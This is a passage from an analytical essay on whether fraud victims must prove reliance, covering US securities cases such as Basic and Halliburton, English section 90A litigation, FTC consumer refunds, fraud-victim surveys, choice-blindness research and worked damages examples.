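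In *Bridge*, the Supreme Court also refused to read a reliance requirement into the racketeering statute RICO, another law that does not mention one. According to *§ 4.2.3 Reliance*, the defendants wanted the Court to borrow the elements of common-law fraud, but the Court replied that reliance was a "specialized condition" of that tort and not a general limit on suits for damages. This weakens the assumption that any private claim about fraud requires reliance. But it doesn't fully answer White, because everyone in *Basic* accepted that reliance was an element under Rule 10b-5 and disagreed about how investors could prove it.

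### Insurance for investors

White used the phrase "a scheme of investor's insurance", quoted from an earlier appeals court decision, to describe a presumption of reliance that defendants could not rebut. Under such a rule, someone who had decided to buy shares months before the company lied could still collect. White was pleased that the majority had rejected that rule, but he thought its ruling still came too close to insurance, because investors could recover by showing little more than that they might have sold at a better price. In *Halliburton*, Thomas argued that the presumption had become insurance because defendants could hardly ever rebut it in practice.

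White was particularly bothered that speculators might benefit. Suppose an investor heard Basic's first denial of merger talks, did not believe it, and bought shares at about $20 because he expected a merger. He could sell at about $30 in December 1978 and still belong to the class of people the denials had supposedly defrauded. To defeat his claim, Basic would have to find him and prove that he had not relied on the price.

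White also argued that any judgment would ultimately come from Basic's shareholders, many of them innocent. Basic had apparently not bought or sold its own shares during the period, so it had made no trading profit at the sellers' expense. Suppose the pump manufacturer has ten million shares outstanding and pays $6 million, or 60 cents a share, to the buyers it misled. A woman who bought 500 shares years before the lie, and still has them, loses about $300 to compensate people who bought later. If the index fund still holds its shares, it pays part of its own compensation.

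The comparison with insurance is only partly fair. An insurer pays for a covered loss even when nobody did anything wrong. Under Rule 10b-5, investors must prove that the defendant had a guilty state of mind and that the misstatement caused their loss, so they recover nothing when shares fall because of a recession. Innocent shareholders would also bear the cost if Nadia, who read the false report, sued on her own and won. The presumption of reliance makes that cost much larger, but requiring proof of reliance would not shift it to the executives who lied.

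The objection is weaker in consumer cases. Figgie received money from sales of its heat detectors, even if its distributors kept much of what customers paid. But when a company lies about its shares without trading them, its shareholders may have to pay for investors' losses that brought the company no corresponding gain.

White also objected that compensating investors who ignored a company's disclosures would remove their reason to read them. Congress required companies to publish this information so that investors could protect themselves by reading it. But professional traders still have a reason to read it, because they can profit from what they learn. And it would be wasteful for a saver whose fund owns shares in 500 companies to read 500 annual reports.

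### The chance to question each claimant

If Ruth sues the man who sold her the van, his lawyer can ask her why she needed it by Monday and why she never mentioned the timing belt. Her answers might defeat her claim. A company facing thousands of claimants cannot realistically question them all, so it may have to pay people who would have admitted, if asked, that the lie made no difference. Defendants see it as unfair to lose a defense because their opponents sue together.

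The objection has merit, because a group suit can increase what a company owes. Take the company that sold a thousand people a $60 water filter with a false claim that it removed lead. Suppose 300 of them bought it only to improve the taste of their water. If everyone gets a refund, the company pays $60,000, including $18,000 to people the claim did not influence.

But requiring proof from each buyer also produces the wrong total damages, because few people will sue over $60. If 20 buyers sue and win, the company pays $1,200, although the lie brought in $42,000. Defendants often value individual questioning because it makes most claims too expensive to bring, rather than for its accuracy.

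Questioning a sample of claimants is a possible compromise. In a suit by investment funds against Barclays, an English judge ordered 20 claimants to complete a full questionnaire about reliance and another 80 to complete a shorter one. In a case against the gambling company Entain, the High Court postponed reliance and causation to a second trial but ordered sample claimants to disclose evidence on both, according to HSF Kramer's *Litigation Developments*.

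Those orders concerned evidence, not damages, but a court could use a similar method to estimate how much a company owes. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen filter buyers said they cared only about taste, the court might reduce the company's total bill by 30 percent. The company would pay about the right amount, although some of the money would still go to the wrong people. The method also depends on buyers knowing why they bought and answering honestly.

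### English investors who read nothing

Section 90A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets investors sue a listed company over misleading statements in its published information or material omissions from it, but the Act expressly requires them to have relied on that information. English courts have had to decide whether relying on the share price meets this requirement.

In *Allianz Funds Multi-Strategy Trust & Ors v Barclays Plc* (High Court, 2024), funds alleged that Barclays had misled investors about its "dark pool", a private system for trading shares. They said Barclays promised to protect clients from predatory traders but ran the system to favor high-frequency trading. New York's attorney general brought a complaint in 2014, and Barclays agreed in 2016 to pay $70 million to the state and the SEC. The funds claimed that Barclays' share price had been too high until the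 truth came out.

Some of the funds said they had read the published information, and others said they had learned its substance from brokers' reports, news articles or meetings. Another 241 claims, worth an alleged £330 million, depended on the share price. The funds making these claims said they had taken the price into account, assuming it reflected what Barclays had published. In some cases they had done this only by tracking an index. They argued that Parliament must have meant to protect passive investors because such investors already made up a large part of the market.

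Mr Justice Leech rejected the 241 claims before trial. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Securities litigation* (2024), he held that investors must show that they read or heard the misstatement, and declined to adopt a broader American approach. The law firm Debevoise, in *Finally, a Consideration of Reliance in a s.90A FSMA Claim* (2024), welcomed the clarity but thought the decision left passive and retail investors with little or no protection under section 90A. Simmons & Simmons' *A challenging outcome for passive Section 90A investors* reports that the funds failed to get permission to appeal and settled in December 2024.

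In March 2025, another judge allowed similar claims to continue in the High Court case *Persons Identified in Schedule 1 v Standard Chartered Plc*. The 217 claimants represented 1,391 funds and sought about £1.5 billion. Roughly half that sum depended on claims by 949 funds that did not say they had read the bank's statements, according to Deminor's *Court Refuses Reverse Summary Judgment or Strike Out in Standard Chartered Litigation*.

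Mr Justice Green was "not convinced" that Leech had been wrong, but he thought a court should decide such a new question after a trial had established the facts. According to Hausfeld's *Will the high court embrace the fraud on the market theory?*, one of his doubts arose because section 90A applies the same reliance requirement to misleading statements and omissions, even though nobody can read information that a company left out. The U.S. Supreme Court solved this problem with a presumption of reliance in *Affiliated Ute*.

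The Court of Appeal gave Standard Chartered permission to appeal in July 2025, according to the law firm Stewarts. But the bank settled before the hearing, Law360's *Standard Chartered settles £1.5bn FSMA ss 90 and 90A investor claim* reported in December 2025. As of October 2026, no English appeal court appears to have decided whether investors can satisfy Section 90A by relying on a share price. The first trial of such a claim, against the mining company Glencore, was due that same month, but the High Court postponed it because of a related criminal prosecution, according to Mondaq's *High Court Adjourns Landmark Securities Class Action Trial*.

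A 2025 ruling on deceit by the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda and several other places, may also affect these cases. *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 2 others* concerned a former Georgian prime minister who had put more than $750 million into two life insurance policies. The court held that a victim of deceit need not have been consciously aware of the false representation. According to Mondaq's *Privy Council holds that there is no legal requirement in the tort*, an unconscious assumption is enough if the defendant's words or actions caused it. For example, a customer can trick a shopkeeper with a forged banknote even though the shopkeeper probably never thinks, "This customer is telling me that the note is real."

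The decision does not bind English courts, though Mishcon de Reya's *Ignorance is bliss* predicts that it will be very persuasive. It is compatible with the theory that deceit interferes with choice, since one person can influence another's choice without the other noticing. It gives passive investors a new argument, because Leech had used the common-law test for deceit. An index fund could argue that it unconsciously assumed Barclays' published information was honest. But it would have to show that Barclays' own words or conduct produced the assumption, which is difficult if nobody at the fund encountered them.

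The legal authority for requiring reliance is stronger in England than in the United States. Parliament wrote reliance into Section 90A for misstatements and omissions, while Rule 10b-5 doesn't mention it. Section 90A doesn't require reliance for claims that a company dishonestly delayed publishing information, and Linklaters (2024) notes that claims over misleading prospectuses, under Section 90 of the same Act, don't require it either. A judge therefore has good reason to think that Parliament included the requirement deliberately.

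### How far these arguments reach

Goldberg and colleagues do not object to the FTC's rule. They regard deceptive-practices laws as regulation that protects the public, so a company can break them without wronging any particular person. They accept consumers' suits under these laws for a similar reason. By 1981, every state had its own version of the FTC Act, and almost all eventually let consumers sue to supplement public enforcement, because officials could not police every deceptive seller.

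White's and Thomas's objections also concern private suits for damages. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act sets out what investors must prove to recover money, and its history does not suggest that the SEC must find an investor who relied on a lie before it can act. An order to stop a practice also does not insure anyone against a loss.

The fairness objection applies more broadly, to any case in which a company has to pay people it cannot question. That includes the refunds the FTC sought from Figgie, even though a public agency brought the case. Requiring buyers to claim their refunds only partly solved the problem.

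## Can people tell that they were misled?

A company that asks to question each claimant assumes that the answers would be informative. If Ruth does not know whether she would have bought the van without the lie about its timing belt, the seller's lawyer may get only a confident guess. Defenders of the traditional rule can reply that plaintiffs in many kinds of cases have trouble proving their claims, and that those who cannot should lose. The strength of that reply depends on what victims of deception do not know, and on whether they would find out by learning of the lie.

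### Three things a victim may not know

People may not know that a statement was false, like the families who trusted Figgie's heat detectors.

People may also be affected by a statement they never came across. A saver whose index fund overpaid for shares in the pump manufacturer lost money because of a quarterly report she had never heard of.

People may also know that a statement was a lie without knowing what they would have done if they had not been lied to. Ruth has been in this position since the belt snapped.

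Suppose a newspaper exposes each lie. The family learns that the detectors are too slow and can complain, ask for a refund or buy smoke detectors. The saver learns that the false report existed, but she can't say that she relied on it, and she can't work out from memory how much it raised the price. Ruth already knew about the lie, but she still can't say what she would have done without it.

People who don't know that a statement is false won't complain about it, so an agency has a good reason to act without complaints. Their ignorance is a weaker reason to presume that they relied on the statement, because a court can ask them once the lie is public. When money is at stake, the case for presuming reliance depends on what people still can't report then, such as how a statement they never saw affected them, or what they would have chosen without one they did see.

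Even then, uncertainty alone is not a reason to favor the buyer. If nobody can say whether Ruth would have bought the van anyway, a court has reason to look for better evidence than her testimony. It needs a further reason to presume in her favor, such as evidence that most people in her position would have acted differently, or a judgment that the person who lied should lose when the facts are unclear.

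### What courts have said about ignorance

Judges who relax the requirement to prove reliance have mostly written about speculation, cost and the needs of class actions, not about whether victims know what influenced them. The Court came closest in *Basic* when it raised the problem of speculation, but it treated this as an unrealistic burden on plaintiffs and did not ask how well people know their own reasons.

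The U.S. Supreme Court has discussed victims' ignorance much more directly in cases about the deadline for suing. In *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010), it explained that the time limit in a fraud case usually starts running only when the victim discovers the fraud, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, because deception "may prevent a plaintiff from even knowing that he or she has been defrauded". Without this exception, a defendant could escape liability by hiding the fraud until the deadline passed.

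The investors in that case accused the drug company Merck of misleading them about its painkiller Vioxx. In March 2000, Merck announced a study in which about 4 in every 1,000 patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 1 in 1,000 taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. Journalists and stock analysts reported the figures and noted that nobody had proved Merck's explanation. Investors therefore had the data early on, but they alleged that Merck had known its explanation was false. The Court held that the two-year clock does not start until an investor could have discovered the necessary facts, including facts about the defendant's state of mind.

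Three years later, in *Gabelli v. SEC*, the Supreme Court refused to give a public agency the same extra time. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the SEC had sued two men in 2008 over an alleged fraud that ended in 2002, and the deadline for civil penalties was five years. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules on securities fraud statute of limitations* (2013) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as saying that most people "do not live in a state of constant investigation" and may not notice a self-concealing injury. In a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, he wrote that the SEC is different because its "very purpose" is to root out fraud and it has many legal tools for doing so.

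Roberts was explaining why the SEC should have less time, but his reasoning also supports letting agencies act without complaints, because someone else has to look for lies if private people do not. Neither decision does much to explain why the law often doesn't require proof of reliance. Both concern ignorance that ends when the victim discovers the fraud, and an investor who discovers it late must still prove reliance, like any other investor.

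### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Lies about some products are especially hard to notice. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, describes how economists classify products by what buyers can find out. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying, while a wine drinker learns what the wine is like after opening the bottle. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Buyers cannot judge the quality of these goods even after using them.

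Repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that when a mechanic replaces brake shoes, the new ones work the same whether or not the old ones were worn out. Similarly, a patient who loses a healthy appendix may not be able to tell that the operation was unnecessary. Buyers can also suspect a fraud that never happened. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last checkup, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed something.

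The figures in Merck's study show how hard it can be to judge a drug from one patient's experience. A Vioxx patient who had a heart attack could not tell whether she would have had one on naproxen or on no painkiller. Only a comparison of many patients could reveal a difference in risk.

Whether buyers can judge a product also depends on what the seller claims, because an exaggerated claim can give an ordinary product a quality that buyers have to take on trust. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list gasoline as an ordinary good with well-known characteristics, and a driver can tell whether her car runs. But she could hardly have checked Amoco's claim that one premium gasoline was better for her engine than another.

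An agency can often find out what individual buyers cannot. It could take a car with sound brakes to a garage suspected of selling unnecessary repairs, or have a laboratory test whether a herbal remedy contains the herb on its label. Once the agency publishes the results, buyers can learn of any deception too.

### Victims who say they lost nothing

Surveys suggest roughly how often people fail to recognize fraud. *The Scope of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) describes a 2011 study by the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large American organization for people over 50. Interviewers questioned more than 700 people whom law-enforcement records listed as fraud victims. Of those under 55, 44.4 percent denied ever having lost money to fraud, as did 63.1 percent of older victims and 70 percent of known lottery-scam victims.

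Those percentages are an imperfect measure of how many victims didn't know they had been misled. The names came from several sources, including victims' own reports and the customer lists of fraudulent businesses. People who had reported a fraud presumably knew about it, so the overall rate of denial would be lower than the rate among people who had not reported one. But a customer list may include people who got their money back or never believed the false claims.

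In 2022, AARP resurveyed 890 people who had said they spent money in situations that were in fact scams, though the earlier survey had not called them scams. This time, 81 percent said they had not lost money to a scam during the period in question. People aged 50 and over were less likely than younger adults to acknowledge a loss (16 percent versus 23 percent).

AARP concluded that 20 million Americans may not know that they were victims. But its own researchers suggested that people might instead have forgotten the episode, or might know that someone lied to them but be too embarrassed to admit it. The survey cannot distinguish among these three explanations.

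The wording of the question also affects how many people report fraud. In a 2013 study that Deevy and Beals cite, 11 percent of people had probably lost money to fraud, judging by their answers to indirect questions, but only 4 percent said yes when asked directly whether they had been a victim of fraud. DeLiema, Mottola and Deevy (2017), in *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud*, avoided the words "fraud", "scam" and "victim" and asked 2,000 adults about bad financial experiences in which someone had persuaded them to pay by lying or hiding information. Half reported losing money this way in the past year, and 52 percent of that group believed that the person or company had deceived them on purpose.

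This is the best evidence here that people often notice they were misled. Some who deny being victims of fraud may just be rejecting the label. But half is probably too high for the whole country. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, and the FTC, using a telephone survey and a different list of frauds, had estimated that about 11 percent of adults were defrauded in 2011.

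Careless answers can also inflate the total, as Deevy and Beals explain. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are victims, and one person in ten gives the wrong answer by mistake. Ten victims will say that nothing happened, but 90 people who lost nothing will report a fraud, so the survey will count 180 victims instead of 100. And a driver who still believes she needed an unnecessary brake repair won't report it, however the question is worded.

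People who notice a fraud do not always report it to anyone who can stop it. Only 14 percent of the victims in the 2017 survey told the police or a government agency. In the 2013 study, 40 percent of victims who had not reported the fraud said they didn't know where to turn, 32 percent wanted to put it behind them, and 27 percent were embarrassed. In more recent AARP figures, 73 percent of people who said they had experienced fraud contacted their bank or another financial institution, 25 percent went to the local police, and only 3 percent kept it to themselves.

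Complaints are a poor guide to which frauds are common, even though agencies receive many of them. The FTC's database recorded about 137,000 fraud complaints in 2001 and more than a million in 2012. But according to a household survey that Deevy and Beals report, people reported 37 percent of identity thefts to law enforcement and only 9 percent of the unnecessary repairs they knew about. An agency that acted only on complaints would learn of a far larger share of the frauds that show up on a bank statement than of those that look like honest service.

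### What people know about their own choices

A buyer who learns of a lie may still not know whether it changed her decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People sometimes had not noticed what influenced them, and sometimes had noticed it but did not know it had affected them.

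PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers in a shopping mall asked passers-by to evaluate four nightgowns and four pairs of nylon stockings. The items in each set were identical, but people tended to prefer whichever was on the far right, and they preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by four to one. When the researchers asked them why, nobody mentioned the item's position.

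This is good evidence that position influenced shoppers as a group, but it can't show which shoppers were influenced. Someone who picked the rightmost pair might have picked it anyway.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving false explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

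People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13 percent). The figure was no more than 26 percent even when it included people who said afterward that they had noticed something. People noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness."

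The explanations people gave are more relevant to testimony than their failure to notice the swap. Some people justified their choice by citing a feature that only the other face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Three raters, who did not know which photographs had been swapped, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and those of choices the person had never made.

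Later experiments found choice blindness for the taste and smell of consumer products, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions. It reports that many people in such studies miss the change even when researchers account for participants' attention and engagement.

These experiments show that a sincere and detailed account of one's reasons can be wrong, but not that such accounts usually are. Little depended on the choice of a photograph, and few people expect a psychologist to secretly swap it for another. Some explanations were clearly based on the original choice. One person said he had chosen a woman because she smiled, while holding a photograph of the other woman, who looked solemn. The experimenters also did not ask people what they would have done with different information, which is what a court wants to know about Ruth.

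Her decision also differs from a choice between identical stockings because the seller's text included an explicit claim about an expensive part, which was an obvious reason to buy. People can probably describe the effect of such a claim better than the effect of an item's position on a table. The psychological evidence casts more doubt on testimony about influences that people would not think of as reasons, such as the layout of a page or the overall impression left by years of cigarette advertising.

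Researchers can also measure influence by showing people different versions of the same offer, without asking anyone to explain a choice. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) describes experiments that he and Jamie Luguri ran on dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. The experiments used large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. Participants spent the first ten minutes of a fifteen-minute study answering questions about themselves. The researchers then led them to believe they had been enrolled in a privacy protection plan.

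In an experiment described by CBS News, a control group could accept or decline a plan, while other participants had to click through increasingly manipulative screens, one of which labeled acceptance as "recommended". The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that participants thought their own money was at stake, although the researchers took no payments and explained the deception afterward. People who saw the aggressive designs were about four times as likely to sign up as the control group, and many did so by accident. Many of the tactics did not make users noticeably angry, so a company using them might receive few complaints.

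Suppose that in an experiment, 10 in 100 people accept a plan when the choice is presented plainly, and 40 in 100 accept it when the design is manipulative. If the design deterred nobody who would otherwise have accepted, it caused 30 of the 40 acceptances. That is a strong basis for presuming that any one of the 40 accepted because of the design, but 10 of them would have accepted anyway, and we can't tell from the experiment which 10.

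Some dark patterns involve no lie and only make it tedious to refuse. A person who signed up by accident may also find out from her next card statement, and can then truthfully say that she never meant to buy anything. *Dark patterns in online shopping* found that every design it tested made people buy more impulsively than a control group did, but the purchases were hypothetical.

### Claimants who gain by saying they relied

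Claimants also have a financial reason to say that they relied on a lie. Ruth may recover nothing if she admits that she would have bought the van on the same terms anyway, so she might claim that she relied on the lie even if she knows she didn't. If a claimant doesn't clearly remember her reasons, the prospect of compensation can also lead her to sincerely believe that she relied on the lie.

The victim surveys are weak evidence of how people would answer in court. Someone who admits to a telephone interviewer that a lottery scam fooled him gains nothing and may feel foolish. When a refund is available, he has a reason to admit it, and perhaps to exaggerate how much he believed.

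However, claimants' self-interest is a poor reason to presume reliance. Suppose all 1,000 people who bought the $60 water filter make a claim, including the 300 who cared only about taste. If half of those 300 lie about their reasons and the court believes every claimant, the company pays 850 people, including 150 who should have received nothing. With an unrebutted presumption, it pays all 1,000. The presumption removes the temptation to lie, but only by paying all 300 who cared only about taste, including the 150 who would have told the truth and lost.

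Almost every kind of suit involves witnesses with a stake in the outcome, and courts usually deal with them by allowing cross-examination and looking for evidence from before the dispute. If Ruth had texted a friend on the day of the sale that she would take any van that ran, or that the new timing belt had convinced her, that text would be more reliable than anything she says after the engine has failed. But few people leave such a record when they buy something like a water filter.

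Cross-examination works better on witnesses who are hiding the truth than on witnesses who do not know it. Suppose two buyers are equally unsure whether a lie affected them. One admits this under oath, and the other insists she would not have bought the product without the lie. The second buyer is more likely to win, although the lie may have influenced both equally. The raters in the photograph experiment could not tell real reasons from invented ones by how certain or detailed they sounded, and a judge may not be able to either.

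## How well the substitutes pick out real deception

If testimony about reliance can't be trusted, a court may do better to use facts it can check, such as materiality, wide circulation and purchase in consumer cases, or price impact in investors' cases. But a court that uses these facts can award money to people the lie did not influence, or give nothing to people it did.

### Screening cases and sorting buyers

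Materiality, wide circulation and purchase are better at screening out weak cases than at showing which buyers relied on the lie. A court will not presume reliance if the seller lied about something trivial, or printed the lie on a leaflet that nobody picked up. But once a case passes the test, the court presumes that every buyer relied on the lie. Suppose one woman bought Figgie's heat detectors because she believed the slides, and her neighbor bought them as a favor to the distributor, his brother-in-law. Both bought after the company had widely circulated a material lie, so the presumption covers both.

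The same three facts also leave out some victims. A buyer may have cared about a detail that would not sway a reasonable person. A salesman may have departed from his script and made a false promise to one family. And a lie can persuade people *not* to buy, as when a false rumor about smoke detectors keeps a household from buying any. These people need some other way to prove their claims.

### A $50 mattress topper

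Suppose 10,000 people pay $50 each for a mattress topper that the maker falsely says relieves back pain. Of these buyers, 6,000 would not have bought it without that claim. The other 4,000 just wanted a softer bed.

If a court knew which 6,000 buyers had relied on the claim, it would order refunds of $300,000. If it presumes that every buyer relied on the claim, the maker pays $500,000, and $200,000 of that goes to people the lie did not influence. If the court instead requires proof of reliance, and 5 percent of the 6,000 provide it, those 300 people receive a total of $15,000 and the other 5,700 miss out on $285,000.

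Here the presumption comes closer to the right total than requiring proof does, but it would not if the lie had influenced fewer buyers. If only 3,000 buyers had bought because of back pain, refunding everyone would overpay by $350,000, while requiring proof would underpay by $142,500. When 5 percent of victims can prove their claims, the presumption comes closer only if the lie influenced more than about 51 percent of buyers. If half the victims could prove their claims, that threshold would rise to two-thirds.

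This comparison treats a dollar wrongly paid as no worse or better than a dollar wrongly withheld. A court might reasonably care more about the victims, since the maker lied to all 10,000 people. It might also care about deterrence. If each topper cost $30 to make and sell, the maker earned $120,000 from the 6,000 extra sales. Paying out $15,000 would leave the maker with most of that profit.

The overpayment shrinks if the court awards only the extra amount the maker could charge because of the lie. If the maker could have charged only $40 without the claim about back pain, the court would award each buyer only what they paid above $40.

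| Who gets paid | Full refund of $50 | Extra price of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 buyers | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| The 6,000 who would not have bought | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| The 300 of them who prove reliance | $15,000 | $3,000 |

Paying $10 each to the 4,000 people who wanted a softer bed is not clearly a mistake. They overpaid because of the lie, much like the index fund that bought shares in the pump manufacturer. Even if the court should have given them nothing, the error is only $40,000, compared with $200,000 with full refunds. But this remedy can shortchange people who bought the topper for their backs. If it is useless to them, they have each lost $50 and get back only $10, which leaves the group $240,000 short.

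A presumption of reliance therefore causes less overpayment when the remedy is the extra price buyers paid because of the deception, as it usually is for investors. Each investor recovers the amount by which the lie inflated the share price when she bought, minus any inflation that remained when she sold.

That amount can be difficult to calculate even for shares. Investors suing Boeing said it had misled them about the safety of its aircraft, and that the truth emerged after a door plug came off a plane in flight in January 2024. Their expert listed techniques he might use to calculate the inflation but did not commit to one. Mondaq's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification In Securities Class Action Against Aerospace Manufacturing* reports that the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed class certification for this reason in July 2026, holding that "a menu of options"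 to choose from later is not a method. The calculation is usually even harder for a mattress topper, because its price does not change from day to day in response to news.

### How many buyers ask for their money

Refunds total $500,000 only if every buyer gets a check. Many settlements require buyers to file a claim, and most don't. In *Consumers and Class Actions*, a 2019 study of consumer settlements, the FTC found a median claim rate of 9 percent. The average, weighted by the number of people notified in each case, was 4 percent.

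At a claim rate of 9 percent, 900 buyers of the mattress topper would collect $45,000. If the claimants were typical of all buyers, $27,000 of that would go to people the lie had influenced. At 4 percent, those people would get only $12,000, less than the $15,000 they would get under the rule requiring proof. The 5 percent figure for that rule is invented, and a demand for proof would probably deter more people than a claim form does. But the comparison suggests that for small purchases, requiring a claim form can defeat much of the purpose of presuming reliance.

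Claim rates do not measure how many people a lie influenced. Some buyers don't file a claim because the lie never mattered to them, while others mistake the notice for junk mail or think $50 isn't worth the effort. A court with the seller's customer records can avoid relying on claims by having checks mailed to every buyer, but then the 4,000 people who only wanted a softer bed also get paid.

In *Striking the Proper Balance* (2013), Howard Beales and Timothy Muris, two former senior FTC officials, objected to the size of refund orders. They argued that the FTC should seek refunds from fraudulent sellers, but generally not from established companies whose advertising claims lacked enough scientific support. A fraudulent seller's product is often worthless, so a full refund roughly matches the buyer's loss. Customers of an established company usually get something useful, and may have bought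 it for several reasons. The threat of having to refund every sale could also make companies drop claims that are true and helpful but expensive to prove.

The mattress topper supports their point about overpayment, since the 4,000 people who wanted a softer bed got one. But it is a stronger argument against full refunds than against any payment, because awarding only the extra $10 avoids most of the overpayment. It is also a weak argument for requiring proof from each buyer, because that requirement would let the maker keep most of its profit from the lie. Figgie is hard to fit into their distinction because the company dishonestly sold a product that had some value.

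### How often companies defeat the investors' presumption

A company can in principle rebut a mistaken presumption, but Justice Thomas complained in *Halliburton* that companies could hardly ever do so in practice. *Testing the Limits of Fraud-on-the-Market* (Roper, Maloney and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It covers 18 federal trial-court orders from 2025 in securities cases where defendants had opposed class certification, excluding certifications that were part of a settlement. Judges certified 12 of the classes in full and the other six in part. The study comes from the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, and Roper had testified as an expert in one of the cases.

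Defendants disputed market efficiency in six cases, but none of the judges denied or limited certification on that ground. Defendants had somewhat more success arguing that a particular statement had not affected the price. Judges excluded some of the alleged misstatements for this reason in suits against Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the oil company Concho. In all three, the defendants succeeded by arguing, based on the Supreme Court's 2021 *Goldman* decision, that the statements did not match the later bad news closely enough. No other economic evidence about price impact succeeded. In the Concho case, the exclusions did not shorten the period for which investors could claim.

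A company could have an excellent defense if traders already knew the truth, but some judges put off deciding this because it is an argument about materiality, which has to wait until after class certification. In a suit against the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, a magistrate judge called this argument "particularly persuasive" but still left it for later. Most securities class actions settle before trial, so a postponed defense may lower the settlement without the court ever ruling on it.

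These results give Thomas some support, but the presumption may survive most challenges because it is usually correct. If important lies about heavily traded companies usually affect the price, companies should usually fail to show otherwise. Finding out how often judges get it wrong would require a better measure of price impact than the evidence the judges had.

The sample is also small, and it omits cases that judges dismissed before certification. Not every ruling from the period favored investors. Behrens (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly January 2026*, reports that a magistrate judge in Texas recommended against certifying a class in a suit against the legal-software company CS Disco because the defendants had rebutted any presumption of reliance. But investors won similar disputes in 2026 against the energy company Anadarko, according to A&O Shearman's *Fifth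 Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly* (2026), and against the retailer Five Below, according to Law360's *Five Below Investors Win Class Cert. In Growth Potential Suit*.

Thomas's complaint is most convincing for individual investors. None of the six partial refusals in 2025 was based on why a particular person had traded, so someone like Victor, who had a deadline, would probably have remained in any of those classes.

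### Meme stocks and efficient markets

An appeals court threw out one of the 12 full certifications. In that case, investors had accused Cassava Sciences of making misleading statements about its trials of an Alzheimer's drug. They sought to represent everyone who bought the company's shares or call options (contracts that give the right to buy shares at a set price) between September 2020 and October 2023, according to the trial judge's order, published by FindLaw.

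Cassava argued that its shares were a meme stock, one whose price rises because of enthusiasm on social media rather than news about the business. The trial judge rejected this argument after applying the standard factors courts use to identify an efficient market, such as heavy trading and analyst coverage.

In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit overturned the certification. Corso (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Unwinds Cassava Class Over 'Meme Stock' Claims* that the court held the judge had not properly considered Cassava's arguments about meme-stock trading. The company's evidence included sharp price swings and limits on short selling. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less. If traders can't sell short, those who know that a share is overpriced have no easy way to push its price down, and the price may stop reflecting public information.

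The Fifth Circuit ruled only that the judge had to analyze the evidence, not that the market for Cassava's shares was inefficient. The decision may still cost investors a $31 million settlement, which they had asked the trial judge to approve in June. Eslinger (2026) noted in *Cassava Investors Ink $31M Drug Suit Deal Alongside Appeal* that the deal could fall apart if the company won its appeal.

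Trial courts had already disagreed about meme stocks, as the law firm Dechert describes. One case concerned Bed Bath & Beyond, whose investor Ryan Cohen retweeted an article critical of the shares and added a moon emoji. Other investors allegedly took this as a signal that he expected the price to soar. It did, then collapsed when it emerged that he had sold all his shares. In 2024, the judge refused to certify a class because the price had become too distorted to reflect information about the company's value. By contrast, a judge in a case against Rocket Companies thought that two days of meme-stock trading did not make the market inefficient for an entire two-month period, though he refused certification on other grounds.

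The Bed Bath & Beyond case shows that an efficiency requirement can exclude people who were misled. Someone who bought because of the moon emoji relied on it directly, whatever else affected the price. The judge warned that the ruling gave market fraudsters no "green light", but few small investors would sue without a class action. As the majority accepted in *Halliburton*, a lie can distort a price even in a generally inefficient market.

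### Two appeals the Supreme Court refused

Companies have asked the Supreme Court to make rebuttal easier, and in 2026 it declined to hear two of these appeals. The refusals left the investors' victories in place but don't mean the justices agreed with the lower courts.

The Court turned down Johnson & Johnson on April 20. The dispute was about whether public information can affect a share price when someone repackages it. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *San Diego County Employees Retirement Ass'n v. Johnson & Johnson* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit had accepted that repackaged information could be a "new signal" to the market. The foundation had filed a brief arguing that this undermines the presumption. If an efficient market already reflects public information, repeating it should not move the price.

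The investors' position is in some tension because they rely on an efficient market to get the presumption and then on a delayed reaction to show that the lie affected the price. But the modest premise of *Halliburton* leaves room for delay, as when Merck's shares fell after the *Wall Street Journal* article. Traders can learn from a prominent article that they missed something in a filing or underestimated its importance. The article may also contain opinions or other bad news, though, so the lie may not be responsible for the whole fall.

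On October 5, the Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal in an investor class action. The real-estate company had announced in November 2021 that it was closing its home-flipping business because it could not forecast house prices accurately. It wrote down $300 million in losses and said it would lay off a quarter of its workforce, and its shares fell sharply. Investors said that executives had previously described the business too favorably. *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* (Wolfe, 2026) explains that this was a "price-maintenance" case, in which investors claim that false statements kept the share price from falling.

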